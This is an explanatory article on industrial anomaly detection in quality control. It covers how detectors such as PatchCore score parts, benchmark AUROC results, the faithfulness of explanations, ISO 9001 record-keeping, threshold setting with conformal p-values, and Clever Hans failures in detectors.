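# Anomaly scores and stated reasons in industrial quality control

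## How an anomaly detector turns a part into a score

In industrial anomaly detection, software learns what good parts look like and measures how far each new part departs from them. Usually, a camera photographs parts on a conveyor belt, a program scores each photograph, and the result goes to the people who run quality control. Human inspectors have traditionally checked parts by eye. *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Applications, Its Challenges, Solutions, and Future Directions* (Alzarooni, Iqbal and colleagues, 2025) describes that work as tedious and error-prone, with verdicts that vary with each inspector's tolerance for risk.

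An anomaly is any departure from the normal examples the detector learned from. It is a defect only if it breaks the product's specification, and many anomalies do not. For example, slightly darker plastic from a new supplier is an anomaly when it first arrives but may be acceptable. The detector gives each part an anomaly score, with higher scores meaning further from normal, and the system flags any part whose score exceeds a threshold. A false reject is a good part that the system flags, and an escape is a defective part that it passes.

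### Why detectors learn from good parts

Most factories have too few faulty parts to teach the software from examples of both good and faulty ones. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2026) puts the fault rate in mass manufacturing at often under 1%. In a public dataset from a Bosch production line, 0.6% of about 1.18 million records are faulty. Faulty parts are especially scarce at the end of the line, because earlier checks have already removed most of them. Identifying them can take skilled labour or special equipment, and some tests destroy the part. A factory can damage goods on purpose, but it must first know which defects to imitate, and artificial damage may not resemble the natural kind. *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021) calls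 this the cold-start problem, in which pictures of good parts are easy to get but specifying every possible defect is costly and complicated.

Wheat and colleagues compared 14 detectors on simulated data with two or ten measurements per part. With fewer than 20 faulty examples in the training data, methods that ignore labels did best. With around 30 to 50, methods that use labels improved sharply, while adding more healthy examples mostly made little difference. These figures may not hold for photographs, but a factory with many labelled rejects has some reason to train on them.

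### Distance to the nearest normal patch

PatchCore, the detector that Roth and colleagues introduced, stores descriptions of small patches from good parts in a memory bank. Each description is a feature vector, a list of numbers that summarises the appearance of a patch and its immediate surroundings. No single number corresponds to a feature that an inspector could name. The vectors come from the middle layers of a neural network that was trained beforehand on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and left unchanged. PatchCore doesn't use the last layers because they are too closely tuned to telling everyday objects apart.

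In the PatchCore implementation in *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026), each image adds 784 patch vectors to the store, so 200 to 300 training images produce about 200,000. PatchCore keeps only a subset, chosen so that every discarded vector is close to a retained one.

A new part goes through the same network. For each of its patches the detector finds the nearest stored vector and measures the distance, and the largest of these distances becomes the part's score. In symbols, with p running over the part's patches and m over the stored vectors:

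score = max over p of ( min over m of ‖p − m‖ )

Suppose the bank holds just three vectors, (1, 1), (4, 1) and (4, 4), and a new part has three patches.

| Patch | Its vector | Nearest stored vector | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| B | (4, 1.5) | (4, 1) | 0.5 |
| C | (7, 8) | (4, 4) | 5 |

Patch C differs from its nearest neighbour by 3 in the first number and 4 in the second, so its distance is the square root of 3² + 4², which is 5. This is the largest patch distance, so the part's score is 5, and with a threshold of 2 the system flags it. Using the largest distance matters because defects are often small. In a photograph of 784 patches, one patch at 5 and 783 at 0.5 give an average of about 0.51, which would make the part look good.

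Now take a second part whose third patch has the vector (9, 4) and whose other two patches are unchanged. The nearest stored vector is again (4, 4) and the distance is again 5, so the score is again 5. The two parts get the same score even though their third patches differ from normal in different directions, and one could be a crack and the other a harmless smear of oil.

Implementations differ in how they compute the score. Roth and colleagues raise it when the nearest stored vector is itself rare among the good parts. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* averages the distances to the nine nearest vectors instead of using one. A score of 5 from one program therefore cannot be compared with a 5 from another, even if both are called PatchCore. The basic method is still in use. *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) applies it with DINOv3,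 a much larger network of about 840 million parameters, and derives the threshold from good parts held back from the bank.

### Other routes to a score

Reconstruction detectors use a network trained to compress pictures of good parts and rebuild them from the compressed versions. Because the network was trained only on good parts, it should rebuild a scratch badly, and the error serves as the score. *Explainable Anomaly Detection in Images and Videos* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes the classic form, the autoencoder. INP-Former, a more recent design, rebuilds feature vectors instead of pixels. Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026) retrained and tested it in *Reproducing INP-Former*. It extracts six vectors called "prototypes" from each test image to represent the image's dominant patterns, and uses them to guide the rebuilding. Most of a defective part is still sound, so the prototypes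 mainly describe sound material and the defect is rebuilt badly. The approach fails if the network copies so well that it reproduces the defect too, which Zhang, Xu and Zhou (2026) call an "identical shortcut" in *LogiCo*.

One-class methods draw a boundary around the good examples. A one-class support vector machine fits a surface enclosing most of them in feature space, and a part scores higher the further it falls outside that surface. Alzarooni and colleagues cite one such detector that found defects in electron-microscope images of crystals with 98% balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on good and defective samples. Neural versions train a network to place good examples close to a single centre and use the distance from that centre as the score. Fully Convolutional Data Description, included in the survey by Wang and colleagues, computes this distance for each region of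 an image, so its output is already a map of scores.

At an inspection station without a camera, a row of test-bench readings, such as torque, pressure and temperature, can serve directly as the vector. The k-nearest-neighbours method scores a row by its distance to the closest rows on record. Local outlier factor compares the density of rows around it with the density around its neighbours. An isolation forest splits the data at random and gives high scores to rows that are separated after only a few splits. For signals that run over time, *PaAno* (2026) also uses a memory bank: a trained network encodes short stretches of normal signal as vectors, and the method stores representative ones to compare with later readings. Wheat and colleagues prefer detectors that output a score rather than a yes or no, because a factory can then decide which error to avoid. Missing a defect is more serious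 in a test for dangerous bacteria in food, where it may put a customer in hospital, than in a check for paint bubbles.

A newer method needs no example pictures of the product. In *Deciding Without Pointing*, Lee (2026) tested Clef-flash, a model that takes a photograph, the product's name and a question, such as whether the part has a visible defect, and returns a probability for each answer. The probability of "true" can serve as the score, though what counts as "normal" then depends on what the model learned in its general training.

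### AUROC and the benchmarks

Researchers usually judge scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random defective part scores higher than a random good one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. If three good parts score 0.5, 1 and 2, and two defective parts score 1.5 and 5, the defective part scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a defective and a good part, and the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Because the calculation uses no threshold, AUROC measures how well a detector ranks parts, but not how many errors it will make at a chosen threshold. Applied to pixels, it measures how well a heat map ranks defect pixels above the rest.

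Four collections of photographs recur in this research. MVTec AD, published by the machine-vision company MVTec, has 5,354 images of fifteen objects and materials and, by the count in *Multi-AD* (2026), 73 types of defect. VisA, released with *SPot-the-Difference Self-Supervised Pre-training for Anomaly Detection and Segmentation* (2022), has 10,821 images of twelve objects, and 1,200 of the images show anomalies.

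MVTec LOCO, with 3,644 images in five categories, adds logical anomalies, in which a required object is missing or a permitted object is in the wrong place. MVTec distinguishes these from structural anomalies, such as scratches, dents and contamination. Logical anomalies are hard for a patch-based detector to catch because every patch of an incomplete assembly may look normal on its own. Roming and colleagues report this weakness in their own system, which has trouble with an empty vial.

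MVTec AD 2 is the newest of these datasets. Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025, *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset*) built it because leading detectors often differed by less than a percentage point on the older ones. It has more than 8,000 images across eight scenarios, which include transparent and overlapping objects, products that vary widely even without defects, and extremely small defects. MVTec supplies only defect-free images for training, varies the lighting in the test images, and keeps the answers to part of the test on its own server.

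The table gives image-level AUROC. The figures for PatchCore and LogiCo, and for INP-Former on MVTec LOCO, come from Zhang and colleagues. The other INP-Former figures come from Liang and Osorio Rivera, and the Clef-flash figures come from Lee. LogiCo is a reconstruction detector that also checks which components appear together and how many there are.

| Benchmark | PatchCore | INP-Former | LogiCo | Clef-flash |
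|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | 0.991 | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.924 |
| VisA | 0.949 | 0.989 | 0.985 | 0.847 |
| MVTec LOCO | 0.756 | 0.793 | 0.963 | 0.710 structural, 0.466 logical |
| MVTec AD 2 | – | 0.634 | – | 0.668 |

Detectors have little left to gain on MVTec AD and VisA. On MVTec LOCO, performance depends on the kind of fault. When Zhang and colleagues ran Dinomaly, another strong reconstruction detector, it reached 0.930 on structural anomalies and 0.737 on logical ones. Specialised designs have closed much of that gap, but sometimes they score lower on other benchmarks. The system in *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (2026) scores 0.991 on MVTec AD with its logical checks switched off and 0.784 with them on. Published scores also vary depending on who runs the code. *SALAD* (2025) reports 0.961 for its own detector on MVTec LOCO, while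 Zhang and colleagues got 0.932 from the same method.

The fall on MVTec AD 2 is much steeper, and changed lighting explains only a little of it. Liang and Osorio Rivera split their results by lighting condition and found that INP-Former scored 0.682 under regular lighting and 0.642 when images were underexposed. They trained the model only once, and each condition has few good images per product, so small differences mean little, but 0.682 is far below 0.997. Marking the defects is also hard on this set. SuperADD's F1 score, which combines the share of defect pixels found with the share of marked pixels that are right, was 57.4% on the hidden test images and 54.4% when the lighting varied.

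A detector with a near-perfect AUROC can still let defective parts through. On MVTec AD, Liang and Osorio Rivera set a threshold two standard deviations above the average score of the good test images. Of the 250 images with the smallest defects, only 63.6% scored above it. They used one threshold for all fifteen categories, and a separate one for each category might work better.

### Five outputs, and three tests of an explanation

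An anomaly detector gives at least a score. Suppose a production line weighs and photographs a vial with too little liquid in it, and the vial scores 5 against a threshold of 2. The system might add a location, usually as a heat map, which is an image that estimates how abnormal each region is or how much it raised the score. PatchCore produces one with little extra computation by mapping each patch's distance to the patch's position in the photograph. The system might instead report contributions, the shares of the score assigned to single inputs, perhaps four-fifths to the weight reading and one-fifth to the photograph. A counterfactual is a minimally changed version of the part that the detector would classify as normal, here the same vial filled to the correct level. A stated reason is a description in words of what is wrong, given with the verdict, such as "fill level too low". These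 descriptions typically come from a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text.

One system can combine these. *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* produces a heat map for structural anomalies and a count of the objects it found for logical ones, and it derives both from the scores it uses for detection. In other systems, a separate model that played no part in the scoring produces the explanation, so a sensible explanation may have little to do with the score.

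A correct explanation agrees with the real defect, as people have marked it. A complete one covers all the checkable facts about the defect, such as its type and place. A faithful one reflects what the detector's decision depended on, whether or not that was the real defect. Papers use these words differently. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which concerns language software, contrasts faithful explanations with plausible ones, which convince people. Lee uses "plausible" for heat maps that agree with the marked defect. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AnomalyJev*, score written explanations on whether they state the right type and place, and call that score "faithfulness", although it measures correctness. Readers who see a product's explanations described as faithful should check which meaning is intended.

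A photograph of a metal nut shows a scratch at the upper left and glare from a lamp at the lower right. Erasing the scratch from the photograph leaves the score unchanged, but erasing the glare drops it below the threshold. The stated reason "scratch, upper left" is therefore correct and complete but unfaithful, because the glare caused the high score. "Scratch" alone is correct but incomplete, and "bright patch, lower right" is faithful but doesn't name a defect. An inspector holding the nut would accept the first reason, but the detector would pass the next scratched nut if it were photographed without the glare, and that nut would go out to the customer.

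## What people need to know about a flagged part

Once a detector flags a part, people at the plant have to decide what to do with it. Suppose a camera station inspects machined pump housings from photographs, and one housing scores 5 against a threshold of 2. It has a thin line on the sealing face, the flat surface where the gasket will sit. The drawing allows scratches up to 0.05 mm deep on the outer surfaces but none across the sealing face, where fluid could leak past the gasket. The table lists the decisions that follow. Plants divide this work differently, and in a small plant one person may fill several of the roles.

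| Decision | Who usually makes it | Information it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Is the mark real? | Operator | Where the mark is, the part itself, a picture of a good part |
| Does it break the specification? | Operator, or quality engineer if in doubt | Type, size and position of the defect; drawing and tolerances |
| Scrap, rework or release? | Quality engineer, sometimes with the customer | Effect on function, cost of rework |
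| What caused it? | Process engineer | Machine, tool, settings, batch, earlier cases |
| Are other parts affected? | Quality and process engineers | Serial numbers, time the fault began |
| Does the detector need changing? | Owner of the model | What raised the score, training pictures, model version |
| Did the plant handle it properly? | Auditor | A record of the decisions above |

The line on the housing could be a scratch, a hair, a streak of dried coolant or a reflection. An operator who knows where to look can often tell within seconds by wiping the face and tilting it under the light. But the score covers the whole photograph, so an operator given only the score has to search the whole housing and then decide whether any mark is a defect. *A Work-Centered Approach for Cyber-Physical-Social System Design* (2021), which deals with aerospace inspection, divides the job into five stages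 and identifies these two, visual search and decision-making, as the most complex and error-prone.

If the line is a scratch, its depth and position determine whether the housing breaks the specification. If it does, the quality engineer may be able to save the housing by milling a little off the face, as long as enough metal remains. Releasing it with the scratch would require a concession, which is permission to use a part that breaks the specification.

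The cause is rarely visible in the photograph. *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026) describes software that relates a defect found by a vision model to process parameters, equipment status and batch information. For the housing, such software might trace the defect to a metal chip that lodged in a clamp at 10:40. The plant would then have to hold every housing from that clamp since then, including those that scored below the threshold. It can do so only if it stored the clamp number and time with each part.

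### A deviation is not yet a defect

Zhang Hui, Wang Yaonan and colleagues wrote a 2026 review of what they call agentic manufacturing visual inspection, in which software chooses its next check based on what it still needs to find out. *工程·新视界｜从“报警”到“判断”* (2026), a notice on the Chinese science-news site 科学网, summarises their argument that an unusual region may be a permitted variation or an effect of the lighting or camera, and that deciding whether it is a defect requires the product specification, dimensional tolerances and process requirements. An anomaly score and a heat map contain none of this information, so they are hardly enough on their own to make that decision.

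The review's remedy is to track the open questions and choose the next step to answer one of them. The system can take a photograph from another angle or under different light, look up a suitable normal example, measure the part, or ask a person. For the housing, moving the lamp would shift a reflection but not a scratch, and a depth gauge would show whether a scratch on an outer surface is deeper than 0.05 mm.

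Other recent systems take a similar approach. *Inspect Before You Decide* (2026) describes one that compares a flagged region with the same region of a normal part, which can show that the difference is harmless. *ADClaw* (2026) describes an agent that turns each inspection step into code that tests a suspected defect. The agent stores the resulting measurements with their sources. But comparison pictures and extra measurements don't replace the drawing.

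The argument is sound for any detector trained only on good parts, because its training included no information about which departures matter. How much this matters in practice depends on the product. If parts hardly vary and the lighting is fixed, nearly every anomaly may be a defect. If only one reading matters, such as a fill level, the plant can check it against the tolerance directly and may not need an anomaly detector. A plant can gauge how much the argument applies to its product by counting how many flagged parts its inspectors later pass.

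### What ISO 9001 requires in the record

ISO 9000, the companion vocabulary to the international quality-management standard ISO 9001, defines a nonconformity as the non-fulfilment of a requirement. An anomaly therefore becomes a nonconformity only when someone can name the requirement that the part fails. Clause 8.7 of ISO 9001:2015 requires the plant to keep a record of the nonconformity, the action taken, any concession obtained and who had the authority to decide. If the plant reworks the part, it must check the part again.

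Clause 10.2, on corrective action, requires the plant to consider what caused the nonconformity and whether similar ones exist or could occur, and to keep evidence of what it did and whether it worked. For parts that pass, clause 8.6 requires evidence that they meet the acceptance criteria and a way to trace who authorised their release. ISO scheduled a revised edition for September 2026, so a plant should check its procedures against the edition named on its certificate.

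For the scratched housing, an adequate entry might read: "Scratch across sealing face, 12 mm long, 0.08 mm deep; drawing allows none. Face milled by 0.15 mm, flatness and thickness rechecked and within limits. No concession. Decided by the shift's quality engineer." An auditor who read only "anomaly score 5, threshold 2, rejected" could learn that the software flagged the housing, but not which requirement it failed or who decided what to do with it. Once somebody retrains the detector, the auditor can't interpret the score either, unless the entry gives the model version.

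None of these clauses requires an account of the software's reasoning, so an inspector can complete the record by examining the housing. If software drafts the entry, its description has to be correct and complete, but it need not be faithful to the software's reasoning. The model's owner does need a faithful explanation, to find out why the detector flagged a sound housing or passed a scratched one.

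Human inspection can leave records with just as little detail. Szklarzewski, George and colleagues (2026), in *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment*, describe how inspectors checked manufactured parts under a process that Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States has since begun to replace. They opened each photograph in a standalone viewer and typed their observations and an accept or reject decision into a spreadsheet. The spreadsheet did not preserve where in the image the defect was or why that spot had led to the decision, and it provided no consistent way to compare inspectors. The case shows what a plant loses when it keeps little more than the decision, though it isn't evidence about score-only software because no detector was involved.

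Szklarzewski and colleagues' BowTie dataset has 1,360 photographs of reflective metal parts, including 119 of rejects, but no outlines of the defects. The team could therefore measure how well 19 detectors sorted good parts from bad, but not how well the detectors' heat maps located the defects.

They also doubted some of the "good" labels. They ran the 19 detectors on the photographs used to train them and picked out every "good" image that at least six detectors flagged. Retraining PatchCore without those images raised its macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for good and defective parts, from 0.500 to 0.764 on one group of trays but lowered it from 0.820 to 0.723 on another. The test set for the first group had only ten defective images, so neither change should be treated as strong evidence. The team recommends that experts review such images selectively, since removing them all can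 do harm.

In the replacement tool, a heat map marks suspicious regions and a second model draws outlines around them. The inspector accepts, rejects or adjusts each outline and separately confirms the verdict on the part. The tool saves both. Inspectors had begun trying it when the paper appeared, but the team had not yet measured its effect on inspection time or consistency.

### What practitioners ask for

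Four studies report what people in industry want from explanations. They are small or come from companies with an interest in the answer, and only one includes a case about inspecting parts with a camera.

*Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from the European research project EXPLAIN (2022–2025), describes a dashboard for operators who inspect finished products. The electronics company Prodrive built it with Marantz Electronics in the Netherlands. The operators needed to know which inspection criterion a product had failed, which component was responsible and where the fault was visible in the image. The guidebook also lists background on the model, such as who labelled its training data and when it was last updated.

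The dashboard showed a heat map and a picture of a compliant component, and users found the picture very helpful. These show where the anomaly is and what a normal part looks like, but the operator still has to work out which criterion applies. The guidebook doesn't say how many people tried the dashboard or give their ratings. More generally, it reports that designers distinguish a model from its explanation, but operators often don't. An operator may therefore trust a poor detector because its heat maps look sensible, or distrust a good one because its heat maps don't.

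Dix, Koltermann and colleagues, in *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, give more detail on another dashboard from the same project. ABB, which makes industrial control systems, built it with the energy company LEAG for a 900-megawatt unit of the Boxberg power station in Germany. An autoencoder scores stretches of sensor data, so what it flags is a period of operation and not a part. The dashboard offers five kinds of explanation:

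- similar situations from the past;
- the contribution of each sensor to the score;
- the actual course of a signal beside the course the model expected;
- alarms that occurred at the same time;
- a short text summary.

The paper calls the expected course, which is the autoencoder's reconstruction, a counterfactual. It notes that this reconstruction does not necessarily reflect the smallest change that would make the situation normal.

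In September 2023, five operators were each interviewed for about 15 minutes and rated the displays from 0 to 4. All five gave the sensor contributions the highest rating, because these would help the control room decide where to send a colleague. Most also gave the highest rating to the comparison of actual and expected signals. Their existing screens have no such display, and finding a sensor's limits takes several manual steps. The similar past cases appealed to them most when somebody had already investigated the cause, because the logbook might then contain a solution. The operators did not rate the text summary, which was added after the interviews.

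The operators also agreed that the software should raise alerts but never intervene on its own. They worried that a colleague who used the button to reject every alert could teach the system to hide real anomalies. Their comments are useful because they know the work, but ABB and LEAG employees wrote the study, and the operators were judging a demonstration on stored data. Nobody tested whether they found faults faster with the software.

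The interviews at the chipmaker Infineon seem to suggest the opposite. In *Explainability Requirements for Industry 5.0*, Mević and Krivić report 15-minute conversations with four engineers, two who keep production running and two who develop new processes. The conversations were about virtual metrology, in which a model predicts a property such as film thickness from machine data so that nobody has to measure it. None of the engineers asked for contribution scores like those from SHAP, a widely used method for dividing a prediction among its inputs. The production engineers wanted to know what was wrong, where to look for the error, and whether the system had detected maintenance or a change of product. The development engineers were more interested in how the model works, how confident it is, and what would happen if they changed a setting.

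Mević and Krivić conclude that existing methods do not match what practitioners need, but their evidence is weak. They asked open questions, such as what information the engineers would need to trust an AI system, and their protocol did not include showing anyone a SHAP chart. The engineers hardly used AI in their daily work, so they had little reason to request a particular technique. There were two people in each role, so the difference between roles could be a difference between individuals. Mević and Krivić describe their findings as exploratory, and Mević is affiliated with Infineon.

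The two studies can be reconciled. At Boxberg, each sensor belongs to a particular piece of equipment, so the crew knows where to go when a sensor has a large contribution. The Infineon engineers wanted similar direction, but a list of contributions from voltages and gas flows may not provide it, especially if several inputs move together and only one is at fault. The engineers would still have to find out why those inputs changed. The EXPLAIN Project describes the same difficulty, noting that such methods often rely on correlations while operators think in terms of causes.

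The largest of the four studies, *The rise of industrial explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2023), comes from a vendor, Siemens. The company interviewed 36 people, including 21 of its own employees, for 45 to 60 minutes each. Service technicians cared about how certain the system was and about the root causes of alarms, while developers wanted help with debugging and testing. The sample included eleven data scientists and eight managers but only two service technicians and one domain expert, so it is a poor guide to what people on the shop floor want. The white paper also ends by promoting Siemens products.

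Across these studies, the people closest to production mostly ask where to look, what normal would be and what to do next. This finding fits the decisions in the table and is plausible enough to guide a first design. But all four studies rely on what people say they want or find helpful. Only an experiment can show whether an explanation makes an inspector's decisions more accurate.

### When a plant needs few reasons

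Some of the people Siemens interviewed saw little use for explanations. Several data scientists preferred to look only at performance metrics, and some participants thought certification could rely on black-box testing, which compares inputs with outputs without examining what happens in between.

For cheap parts, the economics support them. Let q be the share of flagged parts that are actually good, v the value of a part that the plant would otherwise scrap, and c the cost of checking one. If the check is always right, it pays only when

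q × v > c

If half the flagged parts are good, checking a 2-cent bottle cap saves 1 cent on average, but 30 seconds of an inspector's time at €30 an hour costs 25 cents. Even if an explanation cut the check to two seconds, the check would still cost about 1.7 cents. It therefore makes sense to scrap every flagged cap, and one line in the batch record would probably be enough. By the same calculation, a three-minute check of an €80 pump housing costs €1.50 and saves €40 on average.

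The calculation leaves out defective caps that the detector passes, which a policy for flagged caps cannot catch. It also assumes a steady rate of flags. If the line normally rejects 50 caps an hour and suddenly rejects 2,000, the plant needs to know whether a mould has worn out or the camera lens is dirty. A technician can probably find out by examining twenty caps from the reject bin, without an explanation for each of the others.

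## What can be checked from scores alone, and what cannot

Quality staff can decide whether to rely on a detector that outputs only a score without understanding how it works, as they do with a gauge. They test a new go/no-go gauge, which accepts or refuses a part by its size, on parts whose size they already know, and count its mistakes. To test the detector, they run parts that inspectors have already labelled good or defective, count the false rejects and the escapes, and decide whether those rates are acceptable for the product.

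A good argument for score-only detectors is that a plant can test them by their error rates. These record what the detector did with real parts, while an explanation can be convincing and wrong. The test works even when the supplier keeps the design secret, and the plant can give the same parts to its human inspectors and compare the results. But while a gauge responds to one dimension of the part, a photograph's score can also depend on the lamp, the background and the software that shrinks the image, so error rates measured under one set of conditions may not hold under another.

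### Setting a threshold from good parts

Most plants set the threshold from good parts because defective ones are scarce. They need good parts that were not used in training, because a detector tends to give its training parts low scores. In PatchCore, for instance, a patch already in the memory bank has a distance of zero. If a plant holds back 200 good parts and sets the threshold at their third-highest score, two parts exceed it, which is a false-reject rate of 1% on those 200 parts.

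Some software instead sets the threshold at the average score of the good parts plus a multiple of the standard deviation. With two standard deviations, this rejects 2.3% of good parts if their scores follow a bell curve. The largest patch distance in a photograph need not follow one, and for other distributions the rate can reach 20%. Counting the good parts that score above a threshold gives the rate without assuming a bell curve.

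Both methods control false rejects only. How many defective parts escape depends on their scores, which can't be learned from good parts. A plant with some labelled rejects can use both good and defective parts to set the threshold. *From Lab to Factory* (Hönel and Nordqvist, 2025) describes the most common rule, Youden's index, which picks the threshold that maximises the share of defective parts caught minus the share of good parts rejected. It also mentions rules based on cost, which can lead to a different threshold. For example, suppose 50 of 10,000 parts are defective, an escape costs €100 and a false reject costs €5. One threshold catches 90% of the defective parts and rejects 4% of the good ones. A higher threshold catches 80% and rejects 1%. Youden's index is higher for the first (0.86 against 0.79), but its errors cost about €2,490, compared with about €1,500 for the second.

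However the plant chooses the threshold, it should measure error rates on parts not used to choose it. Hönel and Nordqvist divide the defective parts at random into two halves and add an equal number of good parts to each. They train on the remaining good parts, choose the threshold on one half, count errors on the other, and repeat the procedure with new divisions, typically at least five to ten times. All photographs of one part have to stay on the same side of the division.

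*Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) criticises the widespread habit of reporting a detector's results from the point in training when it did best on the test images, which makes it look better than a factory could expect. Some researchers also crop test images to the centre. This reduces false positives, but on a production line it would hide any defect near the edge.

### Why AUROC gives no threshold

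Adding 10 to every score leaves the order of the parts, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. A threshold of 2 would now flag everything.

AUROC doesn't determine how well a detector works at its best threshold. Suppose two detectors both have an AUROC of 0.9. Detector A scores nine-tenths of the defective parts above every good part and the remaining tenth below every good part. Detector B scores a tenth of the good parts above every defective part and the rest below every defective part. In a run of 10,000 parts with 50 defective, A can catch 45 of the defective parts without rejecting any good ones. B has to flag 995 good parts before it catches its first defective one.

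Lee tested Clef-flash, a model that answers questions about a photograph with probabilities, on the logical anomalies of MVTec LOCO. Adding one sentence that described the product's normal composition raised the AUROC from 0.466 to 0.705, but at the default threshold the model then flagged good parts almost as often as anomalous ones.

Thresholds don't carry over between models either. Hönel and Nordqvist trained CS-Flow, a detector that estimates how probable an image's features are among good parts, on photographs of cables from MVTec AD. The best threshold was 0.957, but it rose to 1.251 after they retrained the detector with rotated copies of the same photographs. A cable that scored 1.1 would be flagged under the first threshold and pass under the second, even though the product and the software were the same. The differences can be larger between products, since good pieces of wood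 vary more than good bottle caps.

### The conformal p-value

A raw score is easier to interpret next to the scores of good parts. The conformal p-value makes that comparison by counting. With n held-out good parts,

p = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as high as the new part's) / (n + 1)

If a new part scores 5, and two of 30 held-out good parts score 5 or more, p is 3/31, or about 0.10. A small p means few good parts score that high. It is not the probability that the part is good, which also depends on how common defects are.

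The method assumes that new good parts are similar enough to the held-out ones that nobody could tell which of the n + 1 scores belongs to the new part. The new score is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so a plant that flags every part with a p of 0.05 or less will reject at most 5% of its good parts on average. This holds for any detector and any distribution of scores, but not if the held-out parts all came from one batch and the next batch looks different, or if somebody replaces the lamp. Repeated photographs of the same part don't count as separate held-out parts.

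The smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1), which occurs when none of the n held-out good parts scores as high as the new one. With 30 held-out parts, p cannot go below 1/31, or about 0.032, however defective the new part is. A false-reject rate of 0.1% means rejecting only parts with a p of 0.001 or less, which requires at least 999 held-out good parts.

These rates are averages over all the sets of parts the plant might have held back, and the rate for its actual set may be higher. Flagging everything above the highest of 30 scores rejects 3.2% of good parts on average. But it rejects more than 10% if all 30 come from the lower-scoring nine-tenths of production, which has a probability of 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. With 999 parts, the true rate has about a 5% chance of exceeding 0.3%, three times the target.

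P-values put scores from different detectors on a common scale. A p-value of 0.01 means that about one good part in a hundred scores at least that high, whether the raw score was 5 on one detector or 0.9 on another.

### Scores that look like probabilities

Clef-flash returns a probability, which seems to need no conversion. If its probabilities are well calibrated, about 80% of the parts that get 0.8 are defective. The usual check groups predictions of similar probability, finds the gap in each group between the average prediction and the actual share of defective parts, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If ten photographs each get 0.3 and seven of them show a defect, the gap is 0.4.

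Lee measured a calibration error of 0.392 on MVTec AD, so the probabilities were off by 39 percentage points on average. They were too low for defective parts. Much of the error came from the answer format. In the original question, "true" meant defective. When Lee made "false" mean defective instead, the error on the test images fell from 0.390 to 0.237, while the AUROC changed little, from 0.922 to 0.909. The "30% likely to be defective" that an inspector sees on a screen therefore depends partly on how the question was set up.

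Calibration also depends on the proportion of parts that are defective. About three-quarters of the MVTec AD test photographs show a defect, so a predicted defect probability of 0.3 may be far too low for that set and far too high for a production line where one part in 200 is bad.

A threshold set from good parts avoids much of this trouble because it uses only the ranking of the scores. With a threshold set from thirty normal images, Clef-flash caught 71.2% of the defective parts instead of 43.6%, and it flagged 3.6% of the good ones. Thirty images can't support a much lower false-reject rate, since the limit is 1/31, or about 3.2%. The method is useful in practice because thirty photographs of good parts cost almost nothing and the model doesn't need retraining.

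### Nine flags in ten

The same rates have different implications on a production line. Suppose a plant makes 10,000 parts, 50 of them defective, and its detector performs as Clef-flash did with the new threshold.

| | Defective | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 36 | 358 | 394 |
| Passed | 14 | 9,592 | 9,606 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Of the 394 flagged parts, 358 are good, so only about 9% of the flags are correct. On the benchmark, the same two rates would make about 98% of flags correct, because most of the test photographs show a defect. The share of correct flags depends on the defect rate as well as on the detector, so a supplier who quotes the benchmark share gives the plant very little information.

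For half of the flagged parts to be defective at the same catch rate, false rejects would have to fall from 3.6% to about 0.36% of good parts. The plant would need about 280 held-out good parts to set that threshold by p-value, and raising the threshold would also let more defective parts through. The example assumes that one product behaves like the average of fifteen, which is optimistic for some products. On the pills in MVTec AD, Clef-flash had an AUROC of 0.517, close to guessing.

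In *Comparison of Unsupervised Image Anomaly Detection Models for Sheet Metal Glue Lines*, Chen, Bandaru and colleagues (2025) studied glue-line inspection at a Swedish vehicle manufacturer. Most current systems compare the glue with a predefined shape and often have high false-positive rates, which lead to unnecessary interventions and downtime. The researchers compared 17 anomaly detectors on about 300 images per part, without needing explanations of individual scores, and found that such detectors could reduce both false positives and stoppages.

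### Right for the wrong reason

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, but he got the right answers by watching the unintended gestures of the people around him. Machine-learning researchers use his name for models that get correct results from irrelevant features. Such a model passes an ordinary test as long as the irrelevant feature accompanies the right answer.

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020) looked for this effect in three types of detector: kernel density estimation, which scores a photograph by its pixel-by-pixel distance to photographs of good parts, an autoencoder, and a neural one-class detector. They worked backwards through each detector's calculation to divide the score among the photograph's pixels, and compared the result with the defect as people had marked it. The match ranged from 0 for no overlap to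 1 for perfect agreement. Their "Clever Hans score" is the AUROC minus this match.

| Detector and product | AUROC | Match with defect | Actual defect | What mostly raised the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density, wood | 0.947 | 0.321 | Small holes | Stripes of the grain |
| Autoencoder, bottle | 0.950 | 0.259 | Large contamination in the centre | Fine details near the rim |
| One-class network, zipper | 0.924 | 0.175 | Open zipper | Edge between fabric and background |

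The last two columns describe single photographs, while the numbers cover the whole product. Anyone looking only at the AUROC would have approved all three.

The team attributes these errors to the structure of the detectors and doubts that more training pictures would help. In a photograph with many thousands of pixels, the distances to all the good examples become nearly equal, so kernel density estimation in effect measures the distance to the average good part, and every piece of wood differs from that average in its grain. An autoencoder may reconstruct a large, smooth contamination more easily than the fine pattern on a sound rim. A one-class network discards some image features when computing its score, and these may include the features that show the defect.

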